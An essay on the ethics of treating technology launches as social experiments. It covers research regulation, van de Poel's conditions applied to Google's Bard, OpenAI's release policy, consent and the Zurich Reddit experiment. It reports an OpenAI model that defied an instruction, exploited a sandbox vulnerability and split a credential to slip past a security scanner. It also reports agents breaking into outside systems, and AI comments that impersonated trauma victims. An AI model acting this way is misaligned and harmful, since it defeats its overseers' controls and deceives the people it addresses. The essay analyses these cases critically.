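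Metcalf and Crawford (2016) found that some data scientists were moving towards rejecting research ethics regulation altogether. They argue that the distinction between research and practice, which came from medicine, does not fit data science neatly.

### Mollen's case for common rules

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (2024), Joost Mollen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that earlier writers on exceptionalism overlooked how unevenly ethical rules apply within research itself. Scientific and publicly funded research usually has to follow strict rules, while companies, police forces and other public bodies can often do similar research without them.

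Many of these organisations have ethics committees or codes of their own. Mollen says that the regulation of scientific research differs from such self-regulation in at least three ways:

- someone outside the organisation imposes it;
- it is mandatory; and
- it has real power over whether the research begins or continues.

A company committee that only advises managers meets none of these three conditions. A scientific journal's policy is external, but a company can avoid it by not publishing. The EU's rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI come much closer to meeting all three.

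Mollen considers four differences that might justify the unequal treatment, and rejects them, though one only tentatively.

Company tests might need less regulation than academic research if they are less dangerous. Mollen answers with examples of risky unregulated research, such as the experimental Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and the Dutch police's predictive policing projects, which Amnesty International said violated human rights. Both regulated and unregulated research include risky and harmless studies, so whether a study is regulated is a poor guide to its danger. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of research are equally dangerous on average. If nearly all company tests are harmless, it might be sensible to regulate only the few that aren't, instead of reviewing every one.

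Research on streets and websites may need different rules from research in a laboratory, but universities and companies both do it. If it is acceptable to watch people in public without their consent, it is acceptable for both, and both should still protect the people they watch.

One argument for different rules is that companies usually want better products, while academics want knowledge. Mollen replies that both kinds of research can pursue profit, social improvement or curiosity. A particularly valuable goal may justify an exception to a rule, but it does not justify having no rule. This directly challenges the Common Rule, which defines research by its aim.

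Doctors and lawyers have special duties because of their professions, and academic scientists might too. Grimmelmann (2015), in *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research*, notes that academics design experiences for research participants, while companies design them for users. Mollen doubts that this difference in outlook can determine what people are owed. A university researcher and a company researcher who do the same work are much more alike than a doctor and a lawyer. If duties depended on how a profession saw itself, the strictest rules would apply to the people most willing to accept them. Medical researchers were also slow to accept their own rules.

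Mollen also considers whether academics owe more because the public pays for their work and needs to trust it. But police forces spend public money without facing the same rules, and companies also use public roads and need public trust. Mollen admits that the argument about roles is somewhat inconclusive, and so adds a practical argument that does not depend on it.

### Research that moves to where the rules are weaker

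Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under the most favourable rules. A university scientist who expects a review board to refuse a study could ask a company to collect the data. The scientist would then be analysing existing data, which may not need review. The people in the study would face the same risks without the protection of a review.

Facebook's collaboration with Cornell shows how a partnership could avoid ethics review, although Mollen does not suggest that the Cornell researchers meant to do so. Companies, universities and public bodies now often work together, especially on AI, so there are many opportunities to avoid review on purpose.

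This is a good argument for closing the gap in joint projects, but it does not justify everything Mollen wants. A university could require review whenever one of its researchers helps design a company's experiment, whoever collects the data. That would stop much of the arbitrage without new rules for companies that work alone. To justify regulating those companies, Mollen still has to show that their users deserve the same protection as a university's participants. The four replies support that claim fairly well, at least for research with similar risks.

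Company tests and academic research could share the same rules without adopting the current ones. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that research in real-world settings needs guidelines and independent oversight, but that existing norms cannot simply be carried over. Researchers often could not get everyone's informed consent, or let everyone withdraw, without severely altering the research. For instance, a company testing a self-driving car on a public road cannot get consent from every pedestrian. Rules for such tests would have to rely more on limiting the danger beforehand.

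### Regulate the companies or free the academics?

The argument that companies and academics should follow the same rules could support either stricter rules for companies or looser ones for academics. Grimmelmann (2015) objected that Facebook and OkCupid ran experiments with neither the consent nor the review that a university would normally require. But in a passage that Mollen quotes, Grimmelmann also accepted that if companies need not worry about consent or oversight, "we should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too."

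There is a serious case for relaxing the rules for academics. Review takes time, and Mollen acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether research ethics rules reduce harm. The present system also puts the heaviest burden on the people most likely to publish what they learn. If a psychologist gives up a harmless study of button colours because the paperwork takes too long, the public loses the result, and website visitors are hardly any safer, because companies keep running thousands of similar tests and publish few of the findings.

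Extending the rules to companies would also have drawbacks. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* reports the prevailing view that applying the rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially since most of the added studies would be low-risk. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* warned that Grimmelmann's reading of Maryland's law could make basic experiments and product changes legally risky in many industries. This warning overstates the problem, because the law does not cover ordinary product changes. But a company that could not tell which of its tests the law covered might well stop running some useful ones.

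These are good reasons to exempt academics from review for harmless studies, as the Common Rule already does in part, but not for dangerous ones. Universities should not be allowed to withhold treatment, as happened in the Tuskegee syphilis study, just because a company might get away with it. Universities and companies should both need outside approval for a month-long test of whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely people dependent, but neither should need it to test two button colours.

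Mollen prefers to raise the standards for companies, but leaves the full argument for this to others. Grimmelmann's argument is political. He predicts that companies will have an incentive to help fix the Common Rule's faults if they know they must deal with it, but will fight to stay outside it if they think they already are. He calls self-regulation without oversight "a cruel joke at the expense of users", citing the history of privacy protection. His prediction about incentives is plausible but optimistic, since a company that has to follow a rule may also lobby to weaken it for everyone, including academics.

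## Treating the launch of a technology as an experiment on society

Engineers and philosophers of technology often call a launch an experiment if people can find out what the technology does to society only by using it there. This is looser than the strict scientific sense, which Google's launch of Bard did not meet because it had no randomly chosen control group.

A company can run this kind of experiment without meaning to. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks easily. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one way and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations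 for more than fifty years, but they have learned little from this about storing the waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

Without a control group, a company learns more from a launch about faults in its system than about slow changes in society. A chatbot's maker can trace a wrong drug dose from a handful of conversations. But if students' writing gets worse over two years, there may be too few comparable students who never used a chatbot to tell whether chatbots were the cause.

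### How the idea developed

The idea of social change as an experiment is older than computers. The philosopher John Dewey described new government policies as a kind of experiment, and sociologists in Chicago described city life in much the same way. One of them, Albion Small, wrote in 1921 that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists "for the most part have our experiments arranged for us". Later American researchers sought something closer to a laboratory experiment when they tested guaranteed incomes on families between 1968 and 1982, with control groups where possible. People who call a technology launch an experiment use the word as Small did.

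Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger applied the idea to technology in an engineering ethics textbook first published in 1983. They described engineering as social experimentation and concluded that it needs the informed consent of the people it affects. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote about "real-world experiments" in 1994, focusing mainly on how unpredictable the risks of new technologies are. Other writers have since applied the idea to genetically modified crops, nuclear power and sunscreens containing nanoparticles.

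In 2007 a group of experts advising the European Commission complained that citizens were routinely enrolled, without negotiation, in "experiments which are not called by name". Google did call Bard an experiment, but it did not negotiate with anyone about it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technologies. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so well established that its bad effects are hard to undo.

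Limiting a launch to a small group at first makes the dilemma less severe but does not remove it. Suppose a chatbot starts with 1,000 users, the number doubles every month, and a serious harm takes a year to show. By then the chatbot has about four million users. The company could have kept it to 1,000 people for the whole year, but if the harm affects one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them would have suffered it.

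One response is to try harder to predict a technology's effects. Van de Poel says that predictions will still miss some effects and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, has said that it is not very likely and that nanotechnology raises more pressing worries.

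Van de Poel favors introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and keeping it easy to change. He takes this from several earlier thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted social reformers to try their ideas in a limited part of society first. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought governments know too little to plan comprehensively and have to "muddle through" in small steps. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about technical risks, warned that trying to prevent every foreseeable danger can leave a society less able to cope with an unforeseen one.

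### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI's iterative deployment is a commercial version of this approach. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published by March 2025, explains how the company came to it. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the company could practise for AGI only by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would misuse.

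OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". Releasing each system shows how it fails and how people misuse it, gives society "time to adapt", and lets people benefit sooner. On this view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But if a future model were too dangerous to release widely, the company might restrict it to trusted users or release only things the model had made.

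OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports the argument with a case from inside the company. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. On another task, it split a login credential in two to get past a security scanner.

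OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of this, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the model's work as a whole instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

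The evidence comes only from OpenAI, but it is good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss. It supports a public launch less strongly, since OpenAI itself says the pause worked because access was limited and monitored, and the users were its own staff.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader claim in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story, he said that confronting reality is the only way the company knows to make the technology safe. He said this after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called these incidents lessons in a learning process. OpenAI may well have learned from them, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

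### What OpenAI's argument takes for granted

A company that learns by releasing its technology needs time to study the results before the next release, and competition makes it harder to wait. Google opened Bard less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the timing is unlikely to have been a coincidence. Gradual releases by several companies also add up. If five companies each release a new model every five months, society gets an average of one a month, even if each company thinks it is moving slowly.

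Altman accepts part of this objection. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes him calling the "race dynamic" bad and asking for more caution. Two months earlier, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves. But on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

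A company can slow its AI development on its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company with rivals, though Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

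A product that millions of people use is also difficult to withdraw. OpenAI can replace a bad version of its chatbot quickly, as it did with the flattering update of April 2025. Withdrawing the chatbot itself would be much harder, because people have arranged their work around it and other companies have built products on it. OpenAI sees gradual release as an advantage because it gives society time to adapt, but that adaptation also makes the technology harder to take away, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

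OpenAI soon closed the model's unauthorised GitHub post but could not fully take it back, because other people in the competition had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited the post, including one submitted by an Anthropic model. The method was useful and seems to have hurt nobody, but if the model had published instructions for something dangerous, closing the post would have been just as ineffective at containing them.

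The lessons of a launch also go mainly to the company. OpenAI's staff can study millions of conversations, while outsiders see what the company publishes. OpenAI does publish safety research and tests that others can use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a section on disclosing incidents. But the company still decides most of what to share, and it can use the same lessons to make a product that sells better. Users benefit from an improved chatbot, but people who never use it may face the risk without any benefit.

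Some critics object more to how OpenAI treats uncertainty. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that its 2025 post tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, went further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. MIRI also objected that OpenAI's view leaves companies like OpenAI as the only source of meaningful evidence about alignment.

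MIRI's objection is weak when applied to Bard, which could not have killed everyone, but much stronger when applied to the systems OpenAI hopes to build later. Learning by trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still correct them, so a good record with chatbots does not justify using it for every future system.

### How van de Poel derived his conditions

Van de Poel accepts that society sometimes has to learn by using a technology, and asks when this is acceptable. He starts from four standard principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence, respect for autonomy, and justice. The Belmont Report also includes beneficence and justice. It treats avoiding harm as part of beneficence, and its principle of respect for persons is close to respect for autonomy.

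To find out what these principles require of experimenters, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration (the World Medical Association's rules for medical research), and the section of the Common Rule that lists what a review board must check before approving a study. He labelled each article with the principle or principles that would justify it. For example, he labelled an article non-maleficence if it required researchers to reduce risks, and justice if it protected vulnerable groups or required a fair procedure.

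Nearly every article fitted one of the principles. He added the label "responsibility" for two articles that made particular people responsible for a duty. He found nothing about justice in the Nuremberg Code, perhaps because it was a response to Nazi experiments and nobody has revised it since. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the principles are broad and he could add a label whenever they did not cover an article. Still, the exercise gave him a list of specific duties, and he could ask whether each made sense outside medicine.

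Some principles needed little change, such as point ten of the Nuremberg Code, on stopping a dangerous experiment, which became his third condition. He changed others considerably, such as the Helsinki Declaration's requirement that an ethics committee approve a study, which he turned into approval by a democratically legitimate body.

He dropped a few duties as not applicable. One was the requirement that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, since nobody can weigh risks that are not yet known. He also dropped the duties to register a study and publish its results, so a company launching an AI system could meet all 16 conditions and still keep much of what it learned to itself.

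### The 16 conditions

Van de Poel's conditions, grouped by principle, are:

- **Non-maleficence.** (1) There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. (2) Somebody monitors the data and the risks, with attention to privacy. (3) The people in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. (4) They contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. (5) They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. (6) They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology. (7) They avoid experiments that undermine resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with surprises.
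- **Beneficence.** (8) It is reasonable to expect social benefits. (9) It is clear who is responsible for setting up, carrying out, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. This condition also covers the added principle of responsibility.
- **Respect for autonomy.** (10) The subjects are informed. (11) Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. (12) The subjects can influence how it is set up, run, monitored, evaluated, adapted and stopped. (13) They can withdraw.
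- **Justice.** (14) Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. (15) The possible hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. (16) Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, those who suffer it are compensated.

### Why he replaces individual consent

Martin and Schinzinger wanted informed consent, but van de Poel gives three reasons for not requiring it. It may be very hard to find everyone whom a technology might affect. Even if a company could find them all, requiring their consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. And while a patient can refuse an experimental drug without stopping others from taking it, someone who refuses to live near an experimental reactor has to stop the whole project, because an explosion would also harm the people who refused.

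The third reason is that the necessary information may not exist. Martin and Schinzinger thought subjects should get whatever information a rational person would need, but nobody can supply that if some of the risks are unknown. They also suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring unanimity would give each member of the group a veto, while a majority decision might no longer be informed consent.

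So he uses conditions 10 to 13 together to serve the purpose of consent. People receive the available information, and a democratic body makes the collective decision. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, the subjects must also have a say in how the experiment is run and be able to leave it. The conditions on justice give them further protection.

Van de Poel's argument against giving individuals a veto is convincing for a reactor but less so for a chatbot. Bard's users were easy to identify because they had signed up, and any of them could have refused without depriving anyone else of the chatbot. Van de Poel describes the risks of sunscreens and mobile phones as largely individual, and many of a chatbot's risks are too. His argument applies better to bystanders, such as people whom a chatbot might defame, so a company cannot use it as a general excuse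 for not asking its users for consent.

Altman's remarks show why condition 11 matters. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should accept "bounded risks" that people understand in exchange for the technology's benefits, but not catastrophic ones. This rule is reasonable, but it does not cover a launch meant to reveal risks that nobody yet understands. It also does not specify who accepts the risks on the world's behalf. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on such trade-offs. This is close to what van de Poel asks for, but he wants the decision made before the launch.

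*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) discusses research that deliberately exposes people to something harmful, such as online misinformation, to study it. For cases where individual consent is impractical, the paper suggests group or community consent, public notices, or a waiver from an independent review board.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines AI-written comments from an unauthorised experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. The comments did not disclose that an AI had written them, and some falsely claimed professional expertise or experience of trauma. The study suggests that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult a community, because such an experiment can harm the forum as a whole as well as its individual users. Following Van de Poel's conditions on approval and influence would have led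 the researchers to approach the forum's members or moderators before posting anything.

### Bard and the 16 conditions

The table applies the conditions to Bard's public launch in March 2023. "Unknown" means that the public facts do not settle the matter.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other way to learn | Unknown | Google used trusted testers first, but outsiders cannot tell how much more it could have learned from them |
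| 2. Monitoring and privacy | Partly met | Google asked for feedback, but users do not report harm they fail to notice |
| 3. Able and willing to adapt or stop | Partly met | Google ran Bard on its own computers and could withdraw it, but did not say what would make it do so |
| 4. Containing risks | Partly met | Google limited the length of conversations and warned of errors, but could not control what people did with the answers |
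| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Met | Google went from trusted testers to a waitlist in two countries |
| 6. Flexibility, no lock-in | Met | Bard was free and separate from Google Search, and few people depended on it yet |
| 7. Protecting resilience | Unknown | Nobody knew whether relying on chatbots would make people worse at catching errors |
| 8. Expected social benefits | Met | It was reasonable to expect help with writing and learning |
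| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly met | Google was plainly in charge, but did not say who would evaluate harm or decide to stop |
| 10. Informed subjects | Partly met | Users read that Bard could be wrong or offensive, but bystanders read nothing |
| 11. Democratic approval | Not met | Google made the decision itself |
| 12. Influence | Partly met | Users could send feedback, but had no say in the launch or in whether to stop it |
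| 13. Withdrawal | Partly met | Users could leave, but people affected by someone else's use could not |
| 14. Vulnerable people | Partly met | Google admitted only adults, but a waitlist does not identify adults who are ill or easily misled |
| 15. Fair distribution | Unknown | Nobody had measured who gained and who was harmed |
| 16. Reversal or compensation | Not met | Google could correct Bard for later users, but promised nothing to anyone who had acted on a bad answer |

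Google did best on the conditions that a careful company would want to meet anyway, such as starting small and keeping the product flexible, and worst on those that would have given other people power over the launch or a claim to money. A company can therefore run an experiment competently and still leave out much of what would make it fair to its subjects.

The verdicts hold only for March 2023. Seven weeks later Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard in about 180 countries. That is hard to call a small step, so it is doubtful that the expanded launch met condition 5. Condition 11 also looks slightly different a month later, when Google postponed Bard's launch in the European Union because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy. The regulator was a public body with real power, but it was reviewing privacy rather than deciding whether Bard should be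 released at all. To be useful, the framework has to be applied again each time a company expands a launch.

Some conditions are also much easier to meet than others. Almost any product that people want will bring some social benefit, so condition 8 excludes very little. Condition 11 would have blocked Bard's launch until a public body approved it, and the United States had no such body in March 2023.

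### Is every new product an experiment?

If "experiment" covers every product with unknown effects, it covers nearly every new product, and a regulator cannot use the term to decide which products to examine. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* accepts that being experimental is a matter of degree, and that even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent.

*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog post that explains the framework using the iPhone, offers a way to narrow it. The iPhone had effects that nobody could predict, and it also had the potential to change society significantly if it became popular. If the framework required this potential too, a chatbot that millions of people may consult about their health would be an experiment worth scrutinising, but an app that invents recipes would not. Somebody would still have to estimate a product's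 potential before launch, and OpenAI's staff badly underestimated ChatGPT's. A company could reduce that problem by repeating the estimate whenever the number of users passes a level set in advance.

The philosopher Martin Peterson objects to the whole approach. According to van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Peterson's objection is that it would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Replacing that question has a practical advantage. In March 2023 nobody could say whether chatbots would be good for society, but anyone could ask whether Google had a way to stop Bard and had told its users about the risks. The old question still matters, though, because a company could take careful, well-monitored steps to introduce a technology whose whole purpose was objectionable, such as a tool for harassing people.

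### Who is the experimenter?

A clinical trial has an investigator who is responsible for it. Van de Poel says that a social experiment often has no such person, and that engineers, companies, governments or "maybe even" society may be running it together. This is true of the arrival of chatbots in general, where nobody was in charge of the result. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each released one, and schools and employers decided how to use them.

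For a single product, it is simpler to treat whoever can change or stop the system as the experimenter. Calling society the experimenter would be a mistake, because nobody in particular would have to answer for the experiment. Google was the experimenter for Bard. For the AI agent MJ Rathbun, it was the anonymous operator, though the companies that supplied the agent's models could have cut off access to them.

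This rule fails when the harm comes from many products together. If students stop learning to write because every company offers them a chatbot, withdrawing Google's alone would change very little. Only governments and schools could do much about the combined harm, so they would have to take on some of the monitoring too. Condition 9 requires a clear division of such responsibilities but does not specify how to divide them.

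### Must a launch meet every condition?

Van de Poel treats the conditions as *prima facie* duties, which people must meet unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. He also expects people to revise the list as they use it, and warns against turning it into a checklist. By contrast, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that a clinical trial must satisfy all eight of their principles, and that doing so makes it acceptable.

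Van de Poel's flexibility is sensible for a list that covers both sunscreen and nuclear power. It also makes the list easy to evade, because a company can always claim that the benefits of a launch outweigh any condition it fails to meet. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* asks whether some conditions are essential or whether people may discard them for the sake of social progress, but does not answer.

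If a company defends a launch by what it will learn, the conditions on monitoring, stopping and scaling up, at least, should be essential. A company that does not monitor the results will not learn much, and if it cannot or will not change the product, what it learns will not protect anyone. If it expands before it has learned from a smaller group, it exposes more people to a risk it could have found in that group. A company that fails any of these conditions can no longer justify the launch by what it will learn, so it cannot use that justification to override them.

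Democratic approval is different because a company can learn a great deal without it. Requiring it for every new app would be unreasonable, since a legislature could not examine them all. The case for requiring it is stronger when more people bear the risk without having chosen to, and when the harm would be harder to reverse. There would have been a fairly good case for exempting Bard when it was offered through a waitlist in two countries, but there would be almost no case for exempting an AI agent that can break into other people's computers.

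Nobody has formally tested the social-experiment approach in an institution, according to a chapter summary for an engineering ethics textbook from Oxford University Press. The case for van de Poel's framework therefore rests on argument, and a government that adopted it would have to start small and watch the results.

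## Consent from users and from people who never signed up

Van de Poel's case for collective approval does not excuse a chatbot company from asking its own users for consent. OpenAI might answer that it has already asked, because everyone who uses ChatGPT accepts its terms.

### What ChatGPT's users agree to

The Belmont Report says that consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. Research rules usually add that consent must be for a particular study and that people must be free to leave it.

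OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, include the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." They let OpenAI use people's conversations to develop and improve its products, but have no clause about experiments or A/B tests on users. OpenAI comes closest in its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in May, where it tells users that it processes personal data to "improve and develop our Services and conduct research". Its only example is developing new features. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a summary of the version in force since 10 September, also lists research as a permitted use. OpenAI states in its terms that the privacy policy is not part of them, so it notifies users about research without asking them to agree to it.

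This discloses how OpenAI may use people's data, but not how it may experiment on them. A user learns that the company might study their conversations, but not that it might give users different chatbots to see who comes back more often. Facebook's researchers also treated a data policy as consent to an experiment, in which they made some users' News Feeds sadder.

"Research" in OpenAI's policy could mean counting clicks on a button or testing for a month whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. Even a user who read the policy carefully could not tell which OpenAI meant.

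Whether people agree voluntarily is less clear. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, but a user who likes it and objects only to being tested has to stop using it altogether, and its competitors run tests too.

Users also never decide whether to join a particular test. They accept the terms once, perhaps years before anyone at OpenAI thinks of the test. They can stop using ChatGPT or opt out of model training on their conversations, but neither document offers a way to opt out of tests and keep using the product. Users who do not know about a test also cannot decide to leave it.

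Terms of service therefore do not meet the requirements for consent to research, except perhaps the requirement that consent be voluntary. This hardly matters for most tests, because people expect websites to change and few would want a consent form for a change to a button. It does matter when a company uses the terms to defend a test that users would not expect and might well have refused.

### Consenting to what nobody knows

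Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would consider users' consent invalid even if a company asked for it with a clear form for every risky test. He argues that people can consent only to what they understand, and that advanced AI is unpredictable and unexplainable even to its makers. On this view, a company that releases such a system is experimenting on people without valid consent.

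One reply is that people can consent to uncertainty itself, as the first volunteers to take a new drug do. Researchers cannot list every side effect for them, and where appropriate the Common Rule requires a consent form to warn that a treatment may carry risks that nobody can currently foresee. The volunteers understand the important fact that some risks are unknown. If that were not enough, nobody could validly consent to the first trial of anything, or to other uncertain commitments such as marriage.

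The reply works best when the unknown risks have limits. Volunteers in a drug trial do not know what might go wrong, but they know that any harm would probably happen in their own bodies, after a cautious dose, with a doctor watching. An adult could similarly agree to use an untested chatbot for a month, without being able to predict each answer, if the company explained that it might mislead or upset them in ways its testers had not seen, that staff would watch for this, and that they could switch back at any time.

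Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when a company cannot say how bad the worst result might be. OpenAI could not have given users a sensible limit on the harm from agents that turned out to be able to break into other organisations' systems. Even a user who accepted that uncertainty could not have accepted it on behalf of Hugging Face.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also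 set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the software was driving, and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

The safety driver had taken a job testing cars, but Herzberg had never agreed to take part in the test. She might have learned about it from a sign on the car, but she could hardly have opted out without staying off the roads.

Ordinary drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, but the public accepts this risk partly because drivers must pass a test, obey speed limits and carry insurance. If a company cannot ask the people it endangers for consent, something else has to protect them. Arizona had allowed Uber's tests, so in a sense a public authority had approved them on Herzberg's behalf. But the safety board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. A state's approval does little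 to protect pedestrians if the state does not check how the car brakes.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Volunteers can consent to the risk of falling ill, but they can't consent for family members they might infect. According to *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, researchers are therefore expected to monitor such studies to prevent the infection from spreading, and to tell volunteers about the risk to others. The equivalent for an AI agent is to keep it away from strangers until its operator knows how it behaves, which would have spared Scott Shambaugh the attack by MJ Rathbun.

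Bystanders can also become involved through their data. If a ChatGPT user chooses to connect their phone's address book, OpenAI uploads information about their contacts, including people who do not use its products and did not choose to share their information. It then tells the user if any of those contacts later sign up.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich chose not to ask members of r/changemyview for consent before experimenting on them. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies and counted the deltas, without telling anyone that the arguments came from a machine.

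*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft of their results, sets out the design. The researchers first filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies, based only on the post.
- Personalised replies, which also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another AI model guessed these from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments.
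- "Community aligned" replies, from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes, so the reply wouldn't seem suspiciously fast. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

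Generic replies won deltas 17% of the time, personalised replies 18%, and community-aligned replies 9%. Human comments won them about 3% of the time. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, not to AI or human replies. They also answered 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that were later deleted. The comparison between the AI replies is more reliable. Profiling strangers, the most intrusive part of the experiment, improved the success rate by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

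In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team, the forum's volunteer moderators, listed some of the people the bots had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Presumably this was meant to stop the model from refusing. If so, the researchers knew that consent would have made the profiling acceptable.

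According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher at the university submitted the plan to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one that involved AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The researchers did not inform participants beforehand, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" in the original plan to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

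The university says the researchers are responsible because the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024. But the researchers cited the university's approval when they wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

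The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The ethics committee replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The forum's members learned of the experiment only on 26 April, when the moderators told them.

Reddit then banned the accounts that were still active. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish. The draft went offline, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) still links to a copy.

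### What the released comments show

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the bots' comments, so other researchers could study the tactics without the paper. *How Far Did They Go?* covers 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, more than the draft does, perhaps because the experimenters wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

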